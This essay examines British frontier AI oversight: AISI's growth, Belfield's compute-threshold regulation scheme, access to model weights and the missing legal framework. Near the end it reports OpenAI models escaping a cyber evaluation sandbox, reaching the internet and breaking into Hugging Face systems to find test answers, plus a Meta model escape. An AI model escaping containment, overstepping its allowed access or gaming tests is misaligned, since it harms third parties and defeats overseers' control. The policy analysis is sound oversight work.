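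The Taskforce used its money to recruit quickly. According to OpenMined, a non-profit that worked with it, the Taskforce began with a single frontier AI researcher and after 18 weeks had a team with 150 years of combined experience. That figure is a poor guide to the team's size, since it could mean ten people with 15 years each or thirty with five. The *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* announced an advisory board of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, and people from the national security community.

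By May 2024, the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, well above the 15 to 20 staff that Clark had thought sufficient a year earlier. It had also announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests. Two years later, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute had tested over 30 models.

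Leung's career shows how much this effort has relied on a few people. She was an adviser at OpenAI when she helped to write *Future Proof*. She became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and later also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. In September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would step back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair, and the government had not yet chosen a new adviser. Henry de Zoete, a lead author of the summit memo that Belfield co-wrote, is one of AISI's two directors, according to de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

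Belfield later suggested that independent auditors could assess risks before a company trained a model, so that the national institutes could concentrate on tests. This would also add employers competing for the same small group of specialists.

### Access to models

In his 2024 paper, Belfield wrote that outside tests would require structured access to a model, "and perhaps the weights themselves". He did not explain when testers would need the weights, but the type of access limits what they can learn. A tester who can only send prompts sees the finished product, including any safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the developer switches off the safeguards, the tester can measure what the model can do. With the weights, a tester could also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study its internal workings.

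Holding the weights would also create a serious security problem. Belfield believed that no company could yet reliably protect its models against criminal gangs, and a government copy would give thieves another target. He was therefore sensible to say only "perhaps". AISI should hold the weights only if it has a strong reason to and can protect them at least as well as the developer does.

The companies' promises at Bletchley did not settle what kind of access testers would get. In its third progress report, a few months after the summit, the AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun testing models before release. But Politico reported that some developers had not given it this access, and Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned. The Institute's announcement and Politico's report can both be true, because a developer could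 cooperate on one model and not on another without breaking any law.

Access had improved by 2026. A minister told the Commons in May that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over Mythos, according to an exchange published by Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of testing, so the statement does not show how closely AISI examined each model.

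The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, shows what access can achieve. Researchers tested three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

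AISI cautioned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, with their safeguards on. But the tests do show what might happen if someone stole a model or got round its safeguards. A tester with access only to the public version would have struggled to find this out.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, responded by telling organisations at risk to reassess their resilience, Constantin reported. AISI had no power to make OpenAI withdraw or change the model.

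### A large training run under Belfield's rules

Belfield's scheme for domestic regulation starts from a 2023 executive order in which President Biden required American developers to tell the government about very large training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the scheme's proposed steps do not depend on it.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is ten times Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and twice the threshold of 10²⁶ at which his rules would apply. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. With 50,000 of them, the company would need

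2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds,

or nearly four months. The rules would affect it at four points:

1. Before training, the company tells the government its plans. In a stricter version it also submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those for nuclear power stations. The case covers the abilities it expects the model to have, its security and its plans for testing. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches.
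2. The company explains how it will protect the training process and the weights. Later rules could set a minimum security level, and the intelligence agencies might help it to resist attacks by other states.
3. The government learns which large data centres exist, and auditors receive anonymised reports on how much their chips are being used. The auditors might send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody has declared. The auditor learns whether it is in use, but not what it is computing. Regulators should halt undeclared runs, and could punish the companies responsible.
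4. AISI or another independent body tests the model, during training as well as afterwards, and a regulator decides whether the company may release it. This is the release gate. If the tests do not show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Belfield's main incentive for companies to accept oversight is the supply of advanced chips. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate the 50,000 it needed for a training run. He thought complying would cost companies little compared with training, since they already plan these runs carefully and make only one or two a year.

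AISI currently has no legal power to require any of these steps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identifies ten gaps, including no legal right of access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a release. AISI could ask the company for access and suggest improvements after testing the model, but the company could reject them and release the model anyway.

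The committee's case for legal powers rests on this possibility. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model in time, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about the risk. Belfield made a similar complaint in 2023, when he wrote that Britain had neither sticks nor carrots to go with its money.

### Where the scheme is weak

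Britain could not enforce much of this scheme alone. Belfield designed it for governments whose territory contains the data centres or the companies' headquarters. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the firms behind most of the leading models are headquartered in the United States and China. Britain could inspect data centres on its own soil, but it could not stop an American company from buying American-designed chips for a site in Texas.

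The release gate is more promising, because Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. It would work less well for models whose weights anyone can download. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese models of this kind, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

Another weakness is the use of compute to measure risk, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute. Belfield accepts this imprecision because using compute makes it possible to act before a training run starts.

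Belfield proposes a further safeguard, which appears only in a diagram. A company training a model below the threshold would not have to notify the government, but the model would still undergo tests before release. This would catch some dangerous models that used little compute. It would also mean testing far more models, and Belfield does not say who would do it. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he requires tests before release only for potentially high-risk frontier models.

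Belfield intended the threshold to rise over time, and it would have to rise quickly. He thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030. If compute grew steadily from GPT-4 to that level, the largest runs in late 2026 would use 20 to 30 times the threshold, and far more compute than the run in the example. A number fixed in an Act of Parliament would soon be out of date. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* therefore recommends a narrow law that delegates thresholds and other technical details, so they can change with the technology.

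The release gate also depends on tests providing good evidence of safety. AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A regulator applying Belfield's test to a much stronger model might have to choose between blocking the model indefinitely and accepting evidence it knew to be inadequate. Belfield does not define "acceptably safe", and the first of the ten gaps the committee identified is that Britain has not decided which risks are acceptable.

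Some dangers arise before a model is released. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. Meta reported another escape during testing in August.

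Belfield's security rules focus on preventing theft, which would not have prevented either incident. Regulators could require safety cases to cover the risk of a model getting out, but he does not mention this. The committee wanted stronger controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, and compulsory reporting of incidents.

### A research body or a regulator

People who support new legal powers disagree about whether AISI should have them. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. This would give the power to act to the people who understand the tests.

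The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to become independent of ministers but not to become a regulator, because enforcing rules would threaten its reputation as a trusted technical body. Developers might share less with researchers who could use the information to block a product. AISI's staff might also have to spend their time on legal disputes instead of inventing better tests.

Under Belfield's scheme, AISI and similar bodies would carry out the tests, and regulators would decide what to do about the results. This answers much of the Tony Blair Institute's objection, though developers would still know that AISI's findings could delay a release. A legal right of access would reduce the damage if they became less cooperative. But the scheme needs a regulator to receive the findings, and Britain has not given any regulator this role.

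The government once seemed likely to fill at least part of this gap. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation. Ministers promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They also promised to give AISI a basis in law, though this was a modest step because its purpose was to strengthen AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers.

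By July 2026 the government had become less definite about legislating. According to eWeek, Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that AISI already received early access to recent frontier models. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The promised bill had still not become law in November, when the committee found that Britain had no legal framework.

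In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says that responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. A new AI Taskforce there would direct the government's overall AI strategy. It is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce, the testing body founded in 2023.

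The move brings AISI closer to the Prime Minister, to whom the original Taskforce also reported. But the Cabinet Office is now also responsible for expanding the civil service's use of AI. AISI could have to warn about a model that officials in its own department want to use, which strengthens the case for making AISI independent.
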